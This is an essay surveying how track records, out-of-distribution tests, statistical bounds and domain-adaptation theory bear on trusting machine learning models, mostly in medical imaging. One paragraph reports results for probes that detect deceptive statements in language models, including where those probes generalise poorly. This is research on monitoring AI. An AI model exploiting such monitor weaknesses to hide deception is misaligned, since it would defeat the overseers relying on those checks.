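Grote and colleagues doubt that social indicators, such as a history of proper use and the trust of experts, can show that a machine learning model is reliable. These indicators are most informative in a field with settled standards for using such models. Machine learning has disrupted those standards in medicine and criminal justice, and people still dispute, for instance, how far judges should rely on algorithmic risk scores. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose the understanding of these models that it was supposed to provide.

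In a newer reply, *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that nobody can assess the reliability of such a process without considering its users and the ethical stakes. They add that if the theory is to guide action, the justification must be internal to the person who acts, which usually requires institutions that divide up the work of checking. This seems right for a doctor on a ward. Even if the model is reliable, she has no reason to use it unless she can point to something she has grounds to trust, such as a competent review.

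### Correct answers and knowledge

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), Jonathan Vandenburgh argues that even a reliable model may not deserve trust. Vandenburgh starts with a Covid detector trained on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another. The collections also differed in how much space appeared above the patients' shoulders, and the model learned to use this difference. Vandenburgh compares users of such a model, even if it is right most of the time in practice, to someone who reads 8:14 off a stopped clock at 8:14. That person has a true belief and a reason for it, but doesn't know the time.

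He explains the difference with the safety condition, a common proposal in the theory of knowledge. A belief is safe if it is also true in similar situations where the person would still hold it. To apply this to a model, we keep its output fixed and ask whether the case could easily have been one where that output is wrong.

Vandenburgh illustrates a change of setting with a detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. Suppose it diagnoses Covid in every patient with either disease and in nobody else. In a hospital with 1,000 Covid patients and one SARS patient, 99.9% of these diagnoses are right. In another hospital with 100 of each, half are wrong. On Vandenburgh's view, a doctor at the second hospital doesn't know that a patient has Covid even when the diagnosis is correct, since the patient could easily have had SARS. The first hospital's record is accurate, but it contains almost no sign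 of this problem.

The condition is less strict than it may sound. It requires robustness to the changes that users expect to meet, not to every possible change, and a model can meet it while using an irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh imagines a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number y, again 0 or 1. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0, and when x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3. The irrelevant number affects the calculation but never the answer. Finding a suspicious feature inside a model is therefore a reason to investigate and not proof that its outputs are unsafe.

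Requiring knowledge sets a high standard for some uses. A hospital can reasonably isolate a patient on a probable diagnosis while it waits for a laboratory test. But Vandenburgh is concerned with trust where people believe the output and act on it without checking further, and the standard is more plausible there.

A track record can help show that a model meets this requirement if the record includes the right tests. In the study behind Vandenburgh's example, researchers made images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and the model did worse on them.

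### Equal scores, different mistakes

In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) question whether a model's success rate means the same as a doctor's, and they think the kind of mistake matters too. They imagine an oncologist who has been right in 950 of 1,000 judgments and a medical AI that has been right in 990. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. If only success rates matter, the hospital should believe the AI.

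Rathkopf and Heinrichs borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man called Roger is nearly always right about which photographs show cubes, but he occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. A mistake like that makes people doubt whether he knew what he was talking about the rest of the time. Rathkopf and Heinrichs call a model's error "strange" if it is caused by a change in the input that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and if the answer would strike people who knew the truth as radically wrong. The panda labelled a gibbon is one example, but strange errors also happen with photographs that nobody has tampered with.

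Their chemotherapy example doesn't quite fit this definition. They concede that perhaps no mistake can be radical when there are only two possible answers, and in this example a patient is either eligible or not. The argument works better for a system that chooses among hundreds of neurological diagnoses and might label a brain tumour as meningitis. Even there, the strangeness of the mistakes has to be weighed against how often they happen. With 10 mistakes per 1,000 cases to the doctor's 50, the AI does less total harm unless its average mistake is at least five times as harmful as the doctor's.

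A model's strange errors matter more when someone uses its record to predict how it will perform in a new setting. People know roughly how doctors go wrong, because they are prone to the same errors, and can guess which conditions will make a doctor less reliable. They have no such background knowledge about a network. So even if equal records justify the same expectations of a doctor and a network at the old hospital, they can justify different expectations at a new one.

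Humphreys suggested limiting how far a reliable model's answers may be from the truth, as measured by human judgments of similarity. Rathkopf and Heinrichs answer that nobody can know that a model stays within this limit on every possible input. At best, testers can report that they haven't yet seen it exceed the limit. Vandenburgh doubts that only machines make strange errors, since people also mistake a convincing barn façade for a barn. He thinks what matters is how likely such errors are where people use the model.

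In his 2025 reply to Humphreys, Durán proposes that users diagnose rare but serious errors by running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the error doesn't recur, it may have been bad luck, and users can go on regarding the algorithm as reliable. If it does, they should look for an indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, a face recogniser failed when people put on surgical masks because its indicators were adequate only for uncovered faces. NarxCare, a system that flags possible drug misuse, wrongly flagged a patient because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, and it had no indicator for that possibility.

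Running the algorithm again can catch a temporary computer fault, but it won't explain away many strange errors. An image classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so its mistaken hippopotamus labels will count as systematic errors. Looking for a faulty indicator is more useful, although in all these examples people could identify the gap only after something had gone wrong.

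### One patient, several records

Even a long and honest record doesn't settle which part of it applies to a particular case. Suppose a hospital wants to use a pneumonia model on a 70-year-old woman with asthma, whose X-ray comes from a portable scanner. These are invented results from earlier hospitals:

| Earlier patients | Cases | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
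| Women over 65 | 2,000 | 1,940 | 97% |
| Patients with asthma | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Patients X-rayed with a portable scanner | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Women over 65 with asthma and a portable X-ray | 5 | 3 | 60% |

The woman belongs to all five groups, so the same record supports five different levels of trust in the model's diagnosis. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The last group describes her best, but five cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The larger groups allow more reliable estimates but ignore things that may matter, and nobody can calculate the accuracy for her combination of traits from the separate percentages. The doctor needs some further reason to choose a group, such as knowing that portable scanners blur the part of the lung that the model depends on.

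Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, distinguish the problem of making a single prediction from that of making many at once. They argue that statistical tools can't solve the first problem but can efficiently reduce the second, and that scale helps. Scale could help because, if two ways of grouping patients lead to different predictions for thousands of people, their outcomes will show which predictions were further off. At a new hospital, though, those outcomes don't exist until doctors have started using the model or collected labels to test it.

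## How is performance on new kinds of data measured and recorded?

Before a model is used in a new setting, researchers can test it on labelled data collected there. Their procedures differ in which parts of the model they keep fixed, and the result applies only to those parts. That means the whole model if no weights change, but only the representation beneath the last layer if researchers retrain that layer on the new data.

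### Collecting a second test set

The mildest test collects new data by repeating the process that produced the original test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, drawing new pictures from the same sources and matching the mix of search keywords within each class. For ImageNet, the researchers used only photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Two of them labelled the new CIFAR-10 pictures the way paid students had labelled the originals, and online workers labelled the new ImageNet pictures following the original instructions. The researchers then ran existing models, with their weights unchanged, on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures and 10,000 new ImageNet pictures.

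Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Random sampling explains only about one point of the drop. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. This suggests that the drop didn't come from years of tuning models to the old test pictures, because then the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. Small choices about which pictures to keep can therefore change a model's result by more than ten points.

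Other test sets differ from the original on purpose. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added noise or simulated fog. Others used unmodified photographs from a different source, and for these the researchers counted only the classes both sources shared. Robustness to synthetic changes was at most a weak guide to robustness to natural ones. Researchers still test fixed models this way. *Separators in Enhancing Autoregressive Pretraining for Vision Mamba* (2026) reports that average accuracy on a group of such test sets rose from 55.1% to 56.8%, but that the group is too small to show for which kinds of shift the gain is largest.

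### Leaving out one setting at a time

Researchers who have labelled data from, say, five hospitals can train a model on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat this with each of the other hospitals left out. This gives five out-of-distribution results without collecting new data.

Each round trains a new model, so the average of the five results describes the training method. If engineers then train a final model on data from all five hospitals, as is sensible, that model will not have been tested on an unfamiliar hospital.

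In a variant, researchers train one model on a single setting and test it on each of the others, so all the results describe the same model. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) does this with VLCS, a group of photo collections that share labels. A model trained on one collection, LabelMe, correctly classified 96.63% of the pictures in another, Caltech101, compared with 91.92% for the best rival method.

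Pretraining makes it harder to tell whether a left-out setting is new to the model. Researchers now usually start with a model already trained on a huge general dataset, then fine-tune it (train it further) on their own settings. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) divides the test pictures by whether the pretrained model already matched them well with their correct labels. Most were well matched, so a good score on a left-out setting may reflect what the model learned before fine-tuning.

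### Retraining the last layer

To test a representation, researchers train a new final layer on the frozen encoder, using labelled examples of the new task, and score it on further examples. They call this layer a linear probe. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, define the lowest cost that a representation Φ can achieve on a distribution P as

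C\*(Φ) = min over w of E[ ℓ(w·Φ(x), y) ].

Here w is the list of weights the probe gives the features, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and the average runs over examples from P. The minimum is taken separately for each new distribution, so each gets its own best weights. Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2023), in *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness*, define transferability in nearly the same way, as the expected loss of a new classifier on a frozen encoder. They prove an upper limit on this loss that is lower when the new task is closely related to a reference task the encoder already handles well.

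Retraining the probe shows whether the representation contains usable information about the new labels, but it doesn't show whether the old rule still works. At the zoo described earlier, the grass rule was right only 20% of the time. Suppose the rule uses one feature, which is +1 for pictures with grass and −1 for the rest, and gives it a positive weight for "cow". A probe trained on labelled zoo pictures will give the same feature a negative weight and be right 80% of the time. A hospital that installs a model unchanged gets the old weights, so the retrained score doesn't measure how accurate the model will be there.

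A change in training can raise a model's accuracy while making its representation less useful for other data. Zhang and Bottou trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, a common penalty that keeps weights small. The penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when they trained probes on the frozen features to classify CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the probes scored 29.2% with the penalty and 49.7% without it. Their explanation is that training with the penalty tends to destroy features that look redundant on the training data, although some of these are useful elsewhere.

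In another experiment, they trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting conditions, and joined their representations. Compared with a single copy, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.6% to 78.4%. Probe accuracy on iNaturalist 2018, another recognition task, rose much more, from 37.9% to 49.7%. A single, much wider network matched the joined copies on ImageNet but reached only 38.7% on iNaturalist. The copies had evidently learned different features, which was hard to detect from ImageNet scores alone.

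### The train-by-test table

Researchers can also test the probe on other datasets without changing its weights. They record the results in a table with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The table below gives invented AUCs for pneumonia probes on one frozen encoder at three hospitals, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Probe trained at | Tested at A | Tested at B | Tested at C |
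|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Hospital B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Hospital C | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.96 |

A linear probe for one property identifies a single direction in the representation. That direction is a feature, so each row is the track record of one feature. The diagonal cells, where the training and test hospitals match, contain in-distribution results on held-out patients.

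Comparing the scores within a column shows whether a probe does poorly because the representation lacks the information or because the probe's rule no longer works. At hospital C, the local probe scores 0.96, so the representation contains information about pneumonia there. The probe from hospital A scores only 0.72 because its direction captures that information less well.

A score well below 0.5, unlike one near 0.5, means that the feature still carries information but its relation to illness has reversed. At hospital A, for example, the probe from C usually ranks healthy patients above sick ones. Perhaps C uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, while A uses one for routine checks.

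Researchers now make such tables for probes that detect false or deceptive statements in language models. *TriLens* (2026) reports averages of 0.907 on the diagonal and 0.848 off it. One probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) scored about 0.28 on unfamiliar kinds of falsehood. Even a perfect table needs checking, because the datasets may share a quirk. In *Rift* (2026), every cell between different subjects is 1.000, perhaps because the probe learned a template shared by all the subjects.

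### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from a different distribution, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many distribution shifts, the points formed an almost straight line.

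The line fits much more closely after a rescaling called the probit transform, which replaces an accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. Raw accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line in raw accuracy must stop somewhere, but the rescaled values have no upper limit.

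The table below gives the main results. R² is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures with the same ten labels | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | the old test pictures with simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
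| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues' new test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Rendered household objects | the same task with changed lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| Satellite images | later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera traps, pretrained models | new camera sites | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | new camera sites | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but hardly ever off it.

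Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. The most serious is Camelyon17, which tests whether models can find tumours in tissue images from a hospital not included in training. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, to 95% at the new one. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures reduced R² to 0.44, although noise with the same correlations between pixels as the pictures gave 0.93. The pattern also failed on a version of the camera-trap data with a different split between training and test pictures.

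They offer a simple theory of why lines appear. Picture two classes as round clouds of points with a flat boundary between them. The rescaled accuracy equals the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. Now suppose that the new setting multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also shifts the centres along a random direction. In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so this last change hardly matters. That leaves

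Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy).

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier that is 90% accurate in distribution should be about 81.5% accurate on the new data, and one at 99% should reach about 94.8%.

### Predicting results from the line

Researchers can test some models on the new data and fit a line relating their in-distribution (ID) accuracy to their out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. They can then predict another model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy alone. Recht and colleagues' formula for the new ImageNet pictures, in raw percentages, is 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2. This gives 66.7% for ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the old pictures. The model scored 67.0% on the new ones, but it was also used to fit the formula, so this checks the fit rather than testing a true forecast.

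Fitting the line normally requires labels from the new setting. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a way around this, which Baek and colleagues discovered. When accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree lie on a line with the same slope and intercept, and measuring agreement requires no labels. But in the paper's experiments with spurious correlations, the accuracies formed a moon-shaped curve and the agreement rates lay above it, so accuracy estimates based on agreement would be too high. This makes sense, since models that rely on the same shortcut will make the same mistakes.

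Many people took accuracy on the line as a sign that shortcuts do little harm. If some models relied on shortcuts much more than others, models with the same ID accuracy should get different OOD results, and the points should scatter widely around the line. When the correlation is tight, they hardly scatter. The line also slopes upwards, so changes that helped on familiar data helped on unfamiliar data too. Someone choosing between models could then take the one with the highest ID accuracy.

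However, a tight line would also appear if all the models relied on the same shortcut and lost similar amounts of accuracy when it failed. That loss would put the line well below the diagonal where ID and OOD accuracy are equal. The theory of the two clouds assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned, which is false when the shift reverses a shortcut. A line can also be an artefact of averaging over different kinds of cases.

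### Effective robustness

More accurate models usually do better on all kinds of data, so a high out-of-distribution score may only reflect general accuracy. Taori and colleagues compare a hypothetical model that falls from 80% to 75% on new data with another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the new data, but it loses 14 points while the first loses only 5.

Their measure, effective robustness, allows for this:

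ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy).

The function β gives the baseline accuracy predicted by a line fitted to 78 models with ordinary training. If the line predicts 60% for a model that scores 68%, the model's effective robustness is 8 percentage points.

Most methods designed to improve robustness gave no effective robustness on the natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but its gains on the new photo collections were small. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, while another trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it.

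A model's effective robustness can rise even when its accuracy falls on both old and new data. The classifier in the cloud example scores 99% on the old data and 94.8% on the new, exactly on the line. If it answers half of all questions by coin toss, its scores fall to 74.5% and 72.4%. The line predicts only 67.8% OOD accuracy at 74.5% ID accuracy, so the classifier now has an effective robustness of 4.6 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for ResNet-50, this kind of training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average.

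### A larger transfer study

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested whether the line holds more widely. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 copies of nine kinds of network pretrained on ImageNet and tested them on 172 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets from ten tasks.

Only some pairs gave the rising line. In others, such as Camelyon17, models with nearly the same ID accuracy differed widely on the new data. In still others, every model did very badly on the new data regardless of its ID accuracy, or the two accuracies were barely related. Even the kind of network that did best on new data got an average of 36.4% of the new pictures wrong, compared with 10.1% of the familiar ones.

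Among measurements on familiar data, plain accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on new data. Scores on artificially corrupted pictures added little predictive value beyond it. Accuracy on other unfamiliar datasets from the same task was an even better predictor, which is direct evidence that a track record across settings is informative. However, this evidence rests on rank correlations, which help people pick the better of two models but don't show whether that model is good enough.

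Wenzel and colleagues never saw higher ID accuracy systematically go with lower OOD accuracy, and they recommend maximising ID accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, did find this pattern in several datasets. They warn that studies which keep only the models with the best ID accuracy will miss it, because they discard the models that would reveal it. Raising ID accuracy is still a reasonable default, but a team with labels from even a few unfamiliar settings has a better basis for choosing a model.

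### Current pretrained models

These studies used image models from 2022 or earlier, and newer work confirms only some of their findings. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually stronger changes, still finds that ID and OOD accuracy rise together. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their higher ID accuracy explained the advantage.

In language models, the training data matter most. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 saved versions of models by their loss, a measure of how little probability a model gives to the correct text. Loss on one dataset predicted loss on another along a smooth curve:

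new loss ≈ K × (old loss − E₁)^κ + E₂.

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that training on the given data could reach on the two datasets, and K and κ set the curve's shape. Switching from a transformer, the usual design, to Mamba, a very different one, barely moved the curve, but changing the pretraining data moved it a lot. A curve fitted to models trained on one body of text is therefore unreliable for models trained on another. The curve can also fit well when a model performs poorly. One Mamba model never beat chance on a set of hard science questions, although the curve described its loss there as well as it did on other data. The models the researchers trained themselves had only about 420 million weights, far fewer than today's leading systems.

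Other researchers try to predict how well a model will perform on new data that no one has labelled yet. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that most such methods rely only on signals from the model under test, such as its confidence, and that these signals become less reliable under distribution shift because the model's predictions become biased. The paper's method adds evidence from a second, more general model.

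Bae, Yoo and Ahmed (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, use only models' weights to rank their OOD robustness. Across 116 models for seven kinds of data, the ranking from a single statistic matched actual robustness only weakly. Within groups of models with similar designs and training, a statistic chosen for each group put 92% of pairs of models in the right order. But the researchers chose and evaluated each statistic on the same models, so the method still needs to be tested on others.

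## How much can a run of successes guarantee?

Suppose researchers test a pneumonia feature at ten hospitals whose data was not used in training, and it meets their standard, say 90% accuracy, at every one. The observed failure rate is zero, but the share of all such hospitals where the feature would fall short could still be well above zero. Simple statistics can put an upper limit on that share.

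### From no failures to an upper bound

Surgeons have the same problem with new operations. When keyhole surgery was spreading in the 1990s, some surgeons claimed series of operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication they hadn't yet seen could still happen. If n patients have been treated without it, and n is above 30, the risk could be as high as 3/n.

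Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact figure. Applied to settings, their reasoning is that if a feature fails in a share p of settings, and the results are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After successes in all of ten settings, the upper bound on the feature's failure rate is 26%. If the feature failed in 26% of settings, a run of ten successes would happen one time in twenty, and a higher failure rate would make it rarer. For a large number of settings n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 successes in a row.

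Carter and Woolson use the formula to plan small trials. Up to 31% of patients on a first dose of the cancer drug cisplatin may permanently lose hearing. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is at most 28%. That limit is only slightly below 31%, so the treatment may have achieved very little, and the result justifies little more than a larger trial.

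An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that using the 95% bound in further calculations, out of caution, may lead to worse decisions. For example, a hospital that uses the 26% bound as the new feature's failure rate will reject the feature in favour of an old method that fails in 15% of settings, even if the feature's most likely failure rate is much lower. Winkler and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation, which combines the record with prior knowledge.

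The estimated chance of failure depends on the starting assumption. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, ten successes leave an 8.3% chance that the next setting will be a failure. Another common "neutral" assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives 4.5%. If similar features failed at three of ten earlier hospitals, giving those results the same weight as the new ones makes the estimate 3 in 20, or 15%. This last estimate is the most useful because it draws on evidence about similar features.

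### Why more pictures don't help

Suppose each of the ten hospitals supplied 10,000 X-rays, and the feature was right about all 100,000. The upper bound on its error rate is then about 0.003% for further X-rays from the same ten hospitals in the same mix. But the upper bound on the share of hospitals where it would fall short is still 26%, because the sample still contains only ten hospitals. Ten million X-rays from these hospitals would lower the first bound a hundredfold but would not change the second.

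X-rays from one hospital share its scanners, staff and patients, so each extra one says little about other hospitals. Medical statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, which is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters (here, hospitals) and not within them. With n cases per cluster and a correlation of ρ, *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives the usual design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the sample a study needs:

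design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

In *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, Littenberg and MacLean (2006) calculated the intra-cluster correlation for 112 variables among 8,808 patients at 73 practices in and around Vermont. It was below 0.001 for having arthritis, which has little to do with the choice of doctor, and 0.288 for having an up-to-date kidney test, which depends heavily on the doctor. With about 120 patients per practice, the design effect for the kidney test is 35, so the 8,808 patients provide about as much information as 250 independent ones. Adding patients from the same practices would hardly change this, since the effective number cannot exceed 73/0.288, or about 253.

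A model's accuracy depends on how a hospital takes its pictures, so it is probably more like the kidney test than arthritis. Reports of a track record should therefore show the number of settings at least as prominently as the number of pictures.

### Is the next setting like the earlier ones?

All of these calculations assume that the next setting comes from the same pool as the earlier ones. In *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) make this precise by assuming that the settings are exchangeable, which means that every order of the settings, old and new together, is equally likely. The cases within a setting may depend on one another in any way. In one of their examples, a brain-chemistry study, each electrode is its own setting because electrodes differ in how people build and use them.

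They use this assumption to construct prediction intervals for a new setting. In one version of the method, researchers train a model on some of the settings and then, in each remaining setting, find the margin of error that would cover 90% of the cases. For 95% confidence that the chosen margin will cover at least 90% of cases in the new setting, they sort the m margins from smallest to largest and take number 0.95 × (m + 1), rounded up. With 19 margins, that is the 19th, which is the largest. With ten, it would be the 11th, which doesn't exist, so ten margins are too few for a 95% guarantee. Using the largest of ten gives a guarantee at about 91%, because the new setting has one chance in eleven of needing the largest margin of the eleven.

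The guarantee holds on average over the settings that might come next. Duchi and colleagues show that no such method can guarantee the same coverage for each setting, though approximate guarantees are possible. A hospital that knows it is unusual therefore can't rely on the average figure, which is another instance of the reference class problem.

Exchangeability often fails in practice, because researchers don't choose test hospitals at random. In the Vermont study, the researchers invited all 119 eligible practices and 73 took part. The other 46 may well have been busier or less organised. Hospitals that agree to test a new model early are likely to have modern equipment and staff who can supply clean labels. If the model then goes to hospitals that couldn't have taken part in the tests, neither the 26% bound nor any other figure calculated from the record alone applies to them.

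### Ten settings that count as two

The zero-failure bound also requires independent results. Ten hospitals may use the same make of scanner, or belong to one chain that trains its radiologists together. Ten photo collections may come from the same website. If the feature works in one of these settings, it will probably work in the others for the same reason, so the later successes add less evidence.

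The design-effect formula gives a rough idea of how much less. If the correlation between settings is 0.5, ten of them count as

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent settings. Any number of further settings with the same correlation would never count as more than two. Putting 1.8 into the zero-failure formula raises the bound from 26% to about 81%. This is only an approximation, because statisticians designed the formula for averages. The beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated successes and failures, gives about 75% instead. Either way, the run of ten rules out very little.

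People can't estimate the correlation between results from a perfect record, such as ten successes out of ten, because the estimate requires results that vary. They have to judge it from what the settings have in common. Successes at six hospitals in different countries with different scanners can easily be better evidence than successes at twenty hospitals from one chain.

### Picking the winner

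The discussion so far covers a single feature, chosen before the tests. Researchers often test many candidates and keep the best. Suppose 100 features are all worthless, and each passes the test in any one setting by luck half the time. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of passing in five settings, so on average about three of the 100 will have perfect records, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will. Someone who sees only the features with perfect records will find those records as impressive as that of a feature that works.

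A standard correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates, so that the bound becomes 1 − (0.05/100)^(1/n). The difference is large for short records:

| Settings passed without a failure | Bound for one feature chosen beforehand | Bound for a feature picked from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 78% |
| 10 | 26% | 53% |
| 20 | 14% | 32% |
| 60 | 5% | 12% |
| 100 | 3% | 7% |

However, the number of successes needed grows slowly with the number of candidates searched. A feature picked from 100 candidates needs 26 successes to get the same bound that ten give a feature chosen beforehand, and one picked from 10,000 needs 41.

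Researchers can avoid the correction by keeping some settings aside for a final test. Grote and colleagues describe the general rule that people who choose a model and score it on the same data get estimates that are too optimistic. Data that played no part in the choice give an unbiased estimate, but only once, because after researchers have looked at them, they play a part in any later choice. In the example, half of the lucky survivors would fail in the first new setting. However, researchers can't train on the settings they keep aside or use them to narrow down the candidates.

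Recht and colleagues found little sign that researchers had overfitted to ImageNet's test pictures, despite years of reuse. This is less reassuring about settings, because a worthless feature can easily pass in five settings by luck, while it has almost no chance of doing well by luck on thousands of independent pictures.

### Ben-David's bound for one new setting

Counting treats the next setting as a random draw. Learning theorists have also tried to limit the error in one particular new setting by comparing it with the old one. The best-known result is in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let S be the source, where the training data come from, and T the target, where people want to use the model. For any rule h that assigns one of two labels and belongs to a given class of rules,

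error of h on T ≤ error of h on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

- The error on S is how often h is wrong on data like the training data. People can measure it with labelled source data.
- The divergence d(S, T) compares the inputs. Take any two rules in the class and ask how often they disagree with each other on S and on T. Half of d is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair.
- The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, on S plus on T, that any single rule in the class can achieve.

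To prove the bound, let h\* be the rule that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their error rates there. The divergence limits how much higher that rate can be on the target, and adding h\*'s error rate on the target gives the bound.

Estimating the divergence doesn't require target labels. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier can't separate them, rules of that kind don't distinguish the two sets of inputs. But λ includes an error rate on the target, and measuring that requires labels. As they point out, anyone with enough target labels to measure it accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier.

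The earlier zoo example shows how much can depend on λ. Suppose a rule can use only the presence of grass. Half the pictures contain grass both in training and at the zoo, so the divergence is zero. The grass rule is wrong 5% of the time in training and 80% at the zoo, a total of 0.85. No other rule of this kind has a lower total, so λ is 0.85. The bound is therefore 0.05 + 0 + 0.85 = 0.90, which is correct but too high to be useful. Someone who looked only at unlabelled zoo pictures would find no divergence, and if they assumed that λ was small, they would expect about 5% error.

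If the rules could also use the animal's shape, λ would be smaller, because one rule could then do well on both sets of pictures. But a richer class of rules can also detect more differences between the two sets, so the divergence would rise.

Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews by training classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of one type of product, then applying them to another. They ignored λ, reasoning that a classifier relying on words of praise and complaint should work for any product. Classifiers trained on more distant types of product did make more mistakes on reviews of clothing. But they acknowledge that they had far too little data for the bound to yield meaningful numbers. With finite samples, the bound includes an extra term that depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules in the class can label in every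 possible way, which was 1,601 for their classifiers. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each source, that term alone is nearly 10, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

The theory also covers several sources, which is closer to a track record. A weighted mixture of the sources that resembles the target improves the bound, but adding sources doesn't by itself. Even with a good mixture, the bound contains a version of λ. Finding good weights is hard, and Zhai warns that simple methods of reweighting samples usually don't work as people expect under distribution shift.

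Ben-David and colleagues use this theory to calculate that, with values close to those in the review experiment, once a team has about 3,130 labelled target examples, it does better to ignore the source data, however much there is.

### A guarantee for rules that use few features

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, object that Ben-David's bound is often too large to guarantee anything, even when nobody expects a classifier to fail on the new data. Suppose the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or dog and yellow in every new one. A classifier can tell old photographs from new ones perfectly by looking at that pixel. If the class of classifiers includes such rules, the divergence reaches its maximum and the bound on the error rate exceeds 100%, although the pixel has nothing to do with cats or dogs.

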